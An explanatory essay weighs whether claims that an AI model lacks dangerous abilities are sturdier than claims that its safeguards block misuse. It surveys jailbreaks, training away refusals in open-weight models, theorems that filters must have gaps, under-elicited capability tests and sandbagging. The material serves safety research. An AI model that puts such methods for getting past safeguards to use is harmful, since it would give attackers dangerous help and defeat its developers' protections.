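# Can Only Claims About What an AI Model Cannot Do Withstand Adversarial Users?

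## Two ways to argue that a model is safe from misuse

AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude can explain chemistry, write software and plan experiments, and some of the information they can provide could help a person do great harm. Developers worry most about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), defines misuse as harm that a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause, against the developer's intent. Its example is a hacker who uses a model to help attack critical infrastructure.

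A developer that wants to release a model has to explain why dangerous misuse is unlikely. It can make an inability claim, arguing that the model can't give dangerous help even with every safeguard removed. Or it can make a safeguard claim, granting that the model may be able to give such help but arguing that protective measures keep people from getting it. People in the field disagree about whether either claim holds up when someone tries hard to defeat it.

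### Safeguards, jailbreaks and tests of ability

Safeguards are the measures developers take against misuse of a model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model writes, watch accounts for signs of abuse, and set usage policies. Some safeguards are blunt. For example, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

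An adversarial user deliberately tries to get help that the developer means to withhold. For example, someone who wants to grow a dangerous virus might respond to a refusal by trying another approach. A jailbreak is any way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. Developers test for jailbreaks before release. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company added jailbreaks to a set of thousands of harmful requests, and Grok 4 answered at most about 1% of them. But xAI chose those jailbreaks, and an adversarial user may try others.

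Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and work on most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company concentrates on these because making a CBRN weapon is a long process with many points of failure, so a model would contribute mainly through repeated help over a long time, and much less through a single answer.

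Measuring ability requires different methods, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Testers therefore often use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed, and the fully trained version refused. The first result supports an inability claim, and the second supports a safeguard claim about the same model and task.

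Even a helpful-only model may perform poorly because it lacks a good prompt or the right tools. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. For ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and operates software, OpenAI tried further training, supporting software and a range of prompts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the report that accompanied the release, still described the results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

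Developers compare such results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have said they will require stronger protection. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for these weapons, named CBRN-3, if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy them. "Help" here means uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of causing harm above what other available tools allow. Uplift therefore depends on what the model is compared with, and companies use different comparisons. Anthropic measured uplift against the tools of 2023, while Google DeepMind measured it against having no generative AI.

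*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. Engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. A safety case for an AI model would state an objective, the arguments and evidence that the model meets it, and the conditions under which they hold. The paper's sample objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

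### One request, two arguments

Suppose a person with an undergraduate degree in biology asks a model for help in making a dangerous pathogen.

To defend an inability claim, the developer has to show that the model would not bring this person meaningfully closer to the goal, even if it helped as fully as it could. Nobody can safely run the real experiment, so testers use substitutes: virology questions that specialists find difficult, faulty laboratory protocols to repair, and trials in which novices draft plans with and without the model. If a well-elicited helpful-only model does badly on all of these, and they are good substitutes for the real experiment, then clever wording won't get the person meaningful help.

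A safeguard claim starts from the possibility that the model does well on those tests, so the evidence has to come from the product as people use it. That evidence includes how often the model refuses, how much time and skill a jailbreak takes, whether the model is still useful afterwards, and how soon the developer notices and repairs the gap. The developer also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because a thief who runs a stolen copy can switch the safeguards off. Anthropic made an argument of this form in 2025. Its testers had found that universal jailbreaks took experts significant effort to discover, and that some jailbreaks left the model much less capable.

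*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for the safety of AI into four types, and explains them by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), may be in jail (control), or may be able to steal the diamond but not do so (trustworthiness). Or the head of the security service may give an assurance that the diamond is safe (deference), which for AI would mean relying on the word of a credible AI adviser. An inability claim about misuse is an inability argument in this sense. Safeguard claims usually combine control, which includes filters and monitoring, with trustworthiness, which includes trained refusals and is where the paper puts robustness to jailbreaks. For misuse alone, Shah and colleagues use a simpler division into "inability" safety cases and "red teamed" ones, which rest on testers' attempts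 to break the safeguards.

In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability arguments, then on control, and then on trustworthiness and deference as models grew more powerful. They thought existing models were incapable of causing a catastrophe in any setting where the models could plausibly end up. Developers began to move away from inability arguments fourteen months later.

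### The change of 2025

In early 2025, the leading developers still made inability claims about biology. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below CBRN-3 not to need stronger protection. In June, the technology site BGR reported that OpenAI still placed o3 below "High", the company's threshold for meaningful help to novices.

Anthropic changed course in May with Claude Opus 4, which it released under stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. On 17 July, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as High, though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of small gains could take a model past it without any one of them looking decisive. Seven outside specialists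 spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They rated its answers to biological questions close to expert level, but also found wrong details that could delay a semi-experienced person by months. Fortune (2025) reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, confirmed the company had activated the safeguards without proof of the ability. In August OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way.

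Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, reported that the model had enough technical knowledge in some CBRN scenarios to set off an early warning, and that the company needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the threshold itself. Meanwhile, the company added safeguards, which it justified with an internal safety case.

xAI made the plainest statement of ability on 20 August, when it reported that two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Human experts average 22.1% on this set of hard practical problems. xAI installed filters against biological and chemical weapons requests and rated the overall risk of malicious use as low. That rating is a safeguard claim, since the test scores could hardly support it.

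*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, describes the change and criticizes the companies' claims both before and after it. The post argues that the companies never showed that their previous models lacked dangerous abilities. For the new safeguards, it finds decent evidence of robustness from Anthropic and OpenAI, almost no information from Google DeepMind, and dubious claims from xAI. The companies' own results partly support the criticism about earlier models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average on the virology test, and OpenAI found that even its older GPT-4o scored above the average human baseline on a related set of problems. High virology scores do not mean that a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, but they do suggest that the models had been gradually approaching the thresholds for some time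 before the companies changed their public claims.

### Why "cannot rule out" was enough

None of this required proof that a model was dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes between two kinds of test. A rule-out test sets tasks that a model above the threshold should manage, so a model that fails them is judged to be below it. A rule-in test has to establish that a model has crossed the threshold, which is much harder and typically takes a trial with human participants. Many models will succeed at the rule-out tasks before anyone can complete a rule-in test, and a policy has to settle how to treat them in the meantime. Anthropic's policy treats them as if they had crossed the threshold. When it announced the new protections, Anthropic explained that it must apply the higher standard both to a model that reaches a threshold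 and to one that it has not yet determined to be sufficiently far below. It called the step precautionary, although that rule left it little choice.

The most telling evidence came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only the internet, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave average scores of 25% to the control group, 42% to the group with Sonnet 4, and 63% to the group with Opus 4. Anthropic had decided beforehand that risk would stay acceptable if assisted scores were at most 2.8 times unassisted scores, and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

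Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, below the threshold, but Anthropic judged this too close to rule the ability out. If the control group had averaged 22%, three points lower, the ratio would have exceeded 2.8. With so few participants, a difference that small could easily be chance. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures, so the trial did not show that Opus 4 was over the threshold either.

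Other tests gave similar but inconclusive results. On two long virology exercises, Anthropic counted a score below 50% as ruling the ability out and one above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and about 64%, both between the two thresholds, but Anthropic ruled the ability out for Sonnet 4 on the evidence as a whole, even though the planning trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of that model. Ruling the ability out was therefore a judgement that a different team might have made differently.

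Anthropic gave practical reasons for adding protections to Opus 4 before it knew whether the model needed them. Tests for dangerous abilities are difficult, and their results take longer to interpret as a model nears the threshold. The company also wanted working protections in place before they were needed, and expected to improve them through use. If further study showed that Opus 4 didn't need them, Anthropic could remove them, having used some computing power and wrongly blocked some requests.

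The standard has since spread to cybersecurity and become less rigid where it was first used. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level above High in its framework. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, Anthropic adopted a revised policy in February 2026 that puts less weight on binary thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

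Developers of the leading models of late 2026 mostly say that their models have dangerous abilities, rather than that they might. Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, a judgement it holds "with some uncertainty". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic still makes an inability claim about novel weapons, but for the abilities the two companies concede, the case for release depends on safeguards.

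### Three positions

Some argue that only claims about what a model cannot do hold up against adversarial users, because claims about safeguards depend on a level of attacker effort that nobody has tested. Critics reply that inability claims fail in the same way whenever testers do not find everything the model can do. Others hold that a developer can use safeguards as evidence of safety once someone has measured how hard they are to defeat.

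## The case for relying only on what a model cannot do

Developers test their safeguards before a release, and adversarial users attack those safeguards afterwards, for as long as they like. People who distrust safeguard claims start from this order of events. At its strongest, their argument has four premises:

1. Attackers choose their methods after release. They can study the finished product, share what works and keep trying, whereas the developer had to decide beforehand what to test.
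2. Safeguards leave the ability in the model. Refusal training changes how the model answers a dangerous request, and filters block some answers, but the model keeps the knowledge and skill it would need to help.
3. Tests of safeguards cover only the effort that testers spent. If a team finds no universal jailbreak in a thousand hours, it still doesn't know what ten thousand hours would turn up.
4. An ability that the model lacks leaves nothing to unlock. An attacker who gets past every safeguard on such a model still gets poor help.

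The conclusion is that a developer should rely only on inability claims, at least where misuse could kill thousands of people.

Some of this argument has solid support. Clymer and colleagues warn that users may collectively put more effort into finding jailbreaks than testers did, in which case good results before release are weak evidence of what will happen later. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides evidence on whether dangerous abilities remain behind safeguards. It compared models with and without their safeguards in two open families, Meta's Llama-3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, and found that the gap in dangerous ability widened as the models got larger. The measure is rough, since it multiplies a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its score on harmless ones, and the safeguards on these models were light.

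However, these premises don't quite justify relying only on claims about what a model cannot do. They show that a developer doesn't know how well its safeguards would hold up against more effort than it tested. Rejecting safeguard claims altogether also requires assuming that nobody can usefully estimate how much effort an attack would take or how many people would make that effort. The argument also assumes that a developer can show that a model lacks an ability, but tests of ability can miss things too, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out.

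### Stolen weights, insiders and missing filters

An inability claim is attractive in practice because it would cover many situations in which a model's safeguards are missing or removed. A thief who copies the weights leaves the developer's filters and monitoring behind, and can then train the refusals away. A dishonest employee may have even less to do, because some companies keep versions without safeguards for research, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. Sometimes the developer itself gives customers a way to remove the safeguards. According to the same paper, Google's Vertex AI service let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 (train it further on their own examples) with no restrictions on the data, which made the safeguards trivial to remove.

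A safeguard claim needs a separate assurance against each of these. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example argument for a system that could cause serious harm but operates under restrictions. The argument includes two further assurances, that nobody will modify the system to use its dangerous abilities and that nobody will steal the weights. The corresponding inability claim is that the system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". If that is true, neither the thief, the employee nor the ordinary customer can get enough help from the system to cause serious harm, and it hardly matters whether a filter is on.

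"However it is modified" is a demanding standard, because a thief can also train the stolen copy to be better at the dangerous task. The developer therefore has to show what the model could do after an attacker has modified it, as well as what it can do now.

### From threat scenarios to fine-tuning

Clymer and colleagues explain how to argue this in six steps. A red team, a group that plays the attackers, first lists the ways someone could use an unrestricted model to cause an unacceptable outcome. The team then designs proxy tasks, safe substitutes chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. In the paper's example, the outcome is a terrorist attack with a biological weapon, the plan is to ask a chatbot for detailed instructions, and the proxy task is to correctly answer more than half of a set of questions about developing such weapons.

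The developer then has to show that the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning. Testers do the tasks themselves, train the model on records of how they did them, and test it again. If the model still fails after this training, it probably lacks the ability and isn't just refusing or misreading the question.

That inference needs a fourth step, showing that fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability the model has. Clymer and colleagues concede that nobody has a good understanding of when it does. There may be too few training examples, or the model may be able to do the task in a way they don't show. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises the same worry, that a model might do better with inhuman strategies than by imitating people.

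The last two steps concern what happens after release. The model must remain unable to do the tasks as it learns or as others modify it, and the red team must have been about as good as real attackers at thinking of ways to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues expect that a red team will always miss something, particularly improvements in scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it plan and use tools. They therefore want a margin of safety, which testers can check for by giving the model easier versions of the dangerous task. If it fails even those, a modest improvement is unlikely to make it dangerous. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a very wide margin.

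A developer with a thinner margin could instead watch for better scaffolding and withdraw the model if necessary. But this works only while the weights are secure, because nobody can withdraw a stolen copy. An inability claim therefore covers theft only if the margin is wide enough, and margins shrink as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous ability as "strong" for the confidence they could give, but "weak" for how well they would scale to more powerful AI. They reason that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

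An argument for inability can also be indirect. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) suggests testing models for skills that manipulation requires, such as strategic planning or understanding what other people believe. A model that lacks one of these skills can't manipulate people, provided that the skill really is necessary.

### One branch of a cyber safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) makes this type of argument about cyberattacks. Its main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To support this, the template separates known kinds of attack from novel ones and divides the known kinds into risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. Developers should test the easiest of these first, because a model that can't help with a simple attack probably can't help with a harder one.

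The template fully develops one branch, about a person with some technical background but no security expertise who wants to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model would not raise this person to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

To test this, evaluators use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. One set tests whether the model can discover vulnerabilities, and another tests whether it can exploit them. For comparison, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same challenges with only an internet search, ideally from an experiment. The model then attempts the challenges; in the template's example, it does so as an automated agent with a human overseer. If it stays below the apprentices' level on both sets, the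 result supports the claim.

The remaining step is to show that the testers did not under-elicit the model. Light elicitation may be enough if the attacker is unsophisticated, but for a sophisticated attacker the testers should improve the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain. They should also publish or share enough detail for independent reviewers to check their work. The template covers sandbagging separately and describes it as very unlikely in the models of 2024.

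Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", or ways their argument could fail. A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its model does badly on. A government might use a private collection of software vulnerabilities to train the model better than the testers could. To allow for such advantages, the authors recommend setting the pass marks conservatively.

Novel attacks are harder to handle because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. All three are actions the developer takes, not evidence of what the model can't do, and they fail for a model that anyone can download. So even this detailed inability argument depends on continued control of the model to deal with attacks that can't be tested in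 advance.

### Testing with and without safeguards

If ability is what ultimately matters, developers should at least measure it separately from refusals. Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had published and found that they rarely reported both. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but had not reported how well the finished models refused. Google had reported only on the finished Gemini 1.5. OpenAI had published both kinds of result for o1.

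The paper shows why both matter by comparing four models. It measured ability with about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons, worded mildly enough that the models hardly ever refused. To test safeguards, it turned the questions into open requests, kept the 39 that an automated filter flagged as unsafe, and recorded how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
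|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 looks the same as GPT-4o when only ability is measured, and the same as Claude and Gemini when only refusals are measured. Bowen and colleagues take 60% correct as the limit of acceptable ability. They conclude that OpenAI should strengthen GPT-4o's safeguards before any release, and that o1 might be safe as an online service if its weights stay secure. They also conclude that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even if anyone could download them.

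With a limit of 80%, all four could be suitable for release. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, calls the limits arbitrary, and passing a multiple-choice chemistry test is very different from making a weapon. But real inability claims face the same difficulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counts as "unable" here because someone set the limit five points above its score.

Bowen and colleagues also respond to the objection that a developer who has shown that a model can't do harm need not test its refusals, because one good argument is enough. They reply that developers can use refusal tests on a harmless model to learn whether its safeguards are likely to work on a later, more dangerous one. Their paper supports the premise that developers should plan for safeguards to fail, but not the conclusion that safeguards count for nothing, since they would allow a dangerous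 model to be offered through an online service if it refuses reliably under attack.

### What the theorems show

Three theoretical papers also support the position, arguing that certain safeguards must have gaps no matter how much work goes into them.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider training that makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it. They describe a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved part, with weight 1 − α. Every sentence has a score from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and the bad part's average score stays at or below some negative level whatever the prompt. The two parts must also remain distinguishable, which means that the text they produce differs by at least an amount β per sentence, on a standard statistical measure. Then there is a prompt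 that brings the whole model to within any chosen distance ε of that negative level, and its length in sentences need be no more than

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

This is worrying because the length of the prompt needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Experiments with Meta's Llama models suggest values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. The bad part then has a weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, yet with ε at 0.1 the formula gives a prompt of only about one to seven sentences. Training that made the behaviour another thousand times rarer would add less than a sentence and a half. The paper also reports signs that refusal-style training raises β while it lowers α, which would make the rare behaviour easier to reach, but it leaves this as a conjecture.

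The theorem no longer applies if α is zero, which is how it connects to inability claims. But the experiments tested behaviours such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which show what a model is willing to write. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs correct technical answers, and a prompt can make a model willing to give those answers without making it able to. The theorem also covers the model by itself, with no filter and nobody monitoring the account.

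One result in *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) is that no filter can reliably identify all harmful software. This follows from a classic theorem of computer science, by which no general procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is of a permitted kind. Strictly, the result holds only for idealised computers with unlimited memory, as the authors acknowledge.

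Their other result applies to outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answers by any reversible rule the user supplies, that the user may know a rule the filter doesn't, and that a rewritten text counts as forbidden whenever the original does. Any innocent text might then stand for a forbidden one, so a consistent filter has to block everything or nothing. Real models don't follow complicated rules perfectly, although tools can help them. The paper also argues that a user can sometimes assemble something forbidden from answers that are each allowed. But the user has to know how the pieces fit together, and many novices wouldn't.

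In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, for some models, a filter that uses less computing than the model can't protect it. The proof assumes that cryptographers can make time-lock puzzles, which are messages that take a set amount of computing to open. A model with enough computing power can read a harmful request that a faster, weaker filter can't distinguish from an innocent one. Another theorem covers filters on outputs, including filters that run for longer than the model, but it requires a specially chosen model and standard of harm.

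Ball and colleagues built their models for the proof and call the models' behaviour contrived. They defend this by noting that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. That is a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show that models in use today have the same weakness.

None of the three papers establishes how much work an attack takes in practice. Wolf and colleagues come closest, with a bound on the length of a prompt, but they don't measure how long an attacker would need to find it or how useful the answers would be. The other two prove that perfect filters are impossible under their assumptions. Measurements are still needed to determine whether an imperfect filter may take an attacker months of work to get past, giving the developer time to notice.

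These researchers don't conclude that developers should rely on what a model cannot do, either. Glukhov and colleagues treat the problem as one of computer security and recommend access controls and monitoring of users. Wolf and colleagues favour methods that steer a model while it is running. Ball and colleagues conclude that judgement has to be part of the model, which is a reason to improve training rather than rely on external filters.

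### gpt-oss: a release that rested on ability

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't monitor or withdraw such a model, and users can train away its refusals. The case for release therefore had to rest on what the models could do for malicious users.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out by making the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. They used OpenAI's own training methods to play an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and perhaps several million dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

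They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% while largely preserving its other abilities. They then trained it in biology with a web browser, expert material and laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors that another model had inserted. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

The comparison models were OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold, and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The biology comparisons used a helpful-only version of o3.

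The biology results show how refusals can hide ability. On a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the release version scored zero because it always refused, while the specially trained version beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The trained version still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three internal tests. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and some 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

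In cybersecurity the training made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues put most failures down to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Their other attempts to raise the scores, including training on successful solutions, added no more than four percentage points.

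OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. That conclusion is a much better basis for a release than the refusal rates some earlier developers of open models offered.

The inability claim still has weak points. It depends on an earlier claim, since much of the argument is that gpt-oss falls below o3 and that o3 falls below High. If OpenAI was wrong about o3, the comparison loses much of its value. Wallace and colleagues also relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it how to produce them. Clymer and colleagues had warned that when this method fails to bring out a capability, the failure is weaker evidence of inability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other limitations, including small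 training sets, simple tools and the possibility that an attacker could add back biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out. However, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the same reduction in biological material. The filtering had apparently made little difference, so reversing it might not either.

The claim that the model "can't" solve professional cyber challenges also depends partly on how many times an attacker is willing to try. The researchers estimated that solving 75% of them would take 367 attempts per challenge. They thought this might be feasible for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

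OpenAI justified the release partly by comparing gpt-oss with other models, not only by what it could not do. It argued that on most biology tests some other open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well, so the release would add little to what attackers had. Wallace and colleagues saw that this reasoning could let small steps by different developers add up, and OpenAI had the same worry about its own successive models. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

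### Who holds the strong view

The view that only inability claims deserve any trust is hard to attribute, because the researchers closest to it generally say something narrower. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it offers the "simplest and best understood" argument, which is a reason to start with inability, not to rely on it alone. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to outgrow inability arguments. Wolf and colleagues come closest to the strong view when they write that training which weakens a bad behaviour without removing it "is not safe against adversarial prompting attacks". But they are writing about behaviours rather than capabilities, and they go on to recommend other safeguards.

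*Illusory Safety* (2025), a study from the research group FAR.AI, comes close to making this case for models that users can fine-tune. It found that the strongest fine-tunable models from several leading developers would comply with most harmful requests after further training, and concluded that such models "can be as capable for harm as for good". That is a good reason to judge these models by their abilities, but it doesn't automatically apply to a model that people can reach only through a monitored service.

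Others accept that attackers get past trained refusals but draw nearly the opposite lesson. *AI safety is not a model property* argues that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model, because whether an answer does harm usually depends on how someone uses it.

A demand from the US government may be the closest thing to the strong view in practice. According to *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren't a Thing*, by the AI researcher Goertzel, the government said during its 2026 dispute with Anthropic that the company could make its Fable model generally available again if nobody could jailbreak it. This would require a safeguard to be as reliable as the absence of the ability itself. Goertzel objects that "un-jailbreakable" is a rhetorical notion, not a technical one, since no developer can reduce the probability of every abuse to zero.

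## The case that inability claims are no more secure

When a model fails at a task, testers can only infer that it lacks the ability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that this inference is weak. Completing a task shows that a model has the ability, so tests can put a lower bound on what it can do. They can't put an upper bound on it, because a model that fails might have succeeded with a prompt, tools or training that the testers didn't find.

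More testing doesn't remove the problem, in their view, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. A model that has some of the skills a dangerous task requires might also learn the rest from documents or examples in a user's prompt, and testers can't easily predict whether it will.

This gives inability claims much the same weakness as safeguard claims. A team that fails to get a working laboratory protocol out of a helpful-only model knows as little about what more effort would produce as a team that fails to find a universal jailbreak.

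Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, add two assumptions that an inability claim needs. The testers must have thought of every way an attacker could use the model, and a model that fails the proxy tasks must have no other route to the real goal. Clymer and colleagues had built similar conditions into their six steps, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can yet justify many such assumptions.

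### GPT-4 Turbo and Project Naptime

Barnett and Thiergart's main example dates from 2024. Meta had released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that included exploiting buffer overflows, which are flaws that let an input spill beyond the memory a program has set aside for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date, scored an average of 0.05 out of 1. No model did very well, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models available at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

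Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the test was unrealistically difficult. The model received a program's source code and had to reply with a single input that would exploit it, without writing out any reasoning. Their system, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger, and automatically checked whether an attempt had worked. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose to 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. Barnett and Thiergart describe the three results as 5%, 71% and 100% of the vulnerabilities, but they are average scores that include partial credit. Extra attempts alone can't explain the rise, since twenty attempts with Meta's original prompt scored only 0.20.

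Glazunov and Brand had set out to correct someone else's under-elicitation, but in their first result with Naptime they still missed most of what Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, could do. The model scored 0.26 with twenty attempts, and its score rose to 0.72 when they added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

The gains were smaller on a second set of tests, which covered other memory errors. GPT-4 Turbo's score with one attempt rose from 0.16 to 0.36, but more sensitive crash detection had already raised it to 0.32 without Naptime's tools. Glazunov and Brand also warned that these puzzles are far from real security research. In the puzzles, the target for the model's input is already known and there is always a flaw to find, whereas much of a researcher's work is deciding where to look. Meta may therefore have been right that the models of 2024 posed little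 danger, but its test scores were not good evidence for that.

### Developers' own evaluation reports

Under-elicitation matters most when a developer uses test results to justify releasing its own model. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch, June 2025) examines such reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its main criticism is that the companies rarely explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe.

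One example is OpenAI's o3, which later served as a comparison for gpt-oss. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy to be useful. On the other three, it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still rated o3 below High, while warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI didn't explain how it reached that rating or what result would have changed it.

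An inability claim needs evidence of failure, and OpenAI had mostly published o3's successes, though the scores don't prove that o3 was dangerous. The shortage of evidence of failure also weakens the case for gpt-oss, which relied partly on the comparison with o3.

Stein-Perlman also accuses the companies of under-elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. That is 0.30 above Anthropic's score for the same model, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman assumes that weaker elicitation explains the difference. Google DeepMind at first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research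 ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

These two cases concern AI research, not weapons, and Stein-Perlman calls the examples of poor elicitation "cherry-picked", because companies publish too little for a systematic check. The cases show that leading developers sometimes under-elicit their models, but not how often. Later in 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared developers' chemical and biological test reports with a reporting standard and also found that they disclosed little in some areas.

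### What safety frameworks promise

A developer could answer some of this criticism by committing to test as hard as a likely attacker would. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) looked for such commitments in twelve companies' policies. Their 65 criteria included whether a company had given reasons to think its elicitation would match the efforts of potential attackers, and whether outsiders would repeat its tests.

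| Company | Elicitation matches likely attackers | Outsiders repeat the tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% |
| Meta | 50% | 10% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 0% | 10% |
| Nvidia, Magic, Naver, Cohere | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI scored highest on elicitation because it described several methods in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged that testers need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but gave no quantities. Five companies scored zero.

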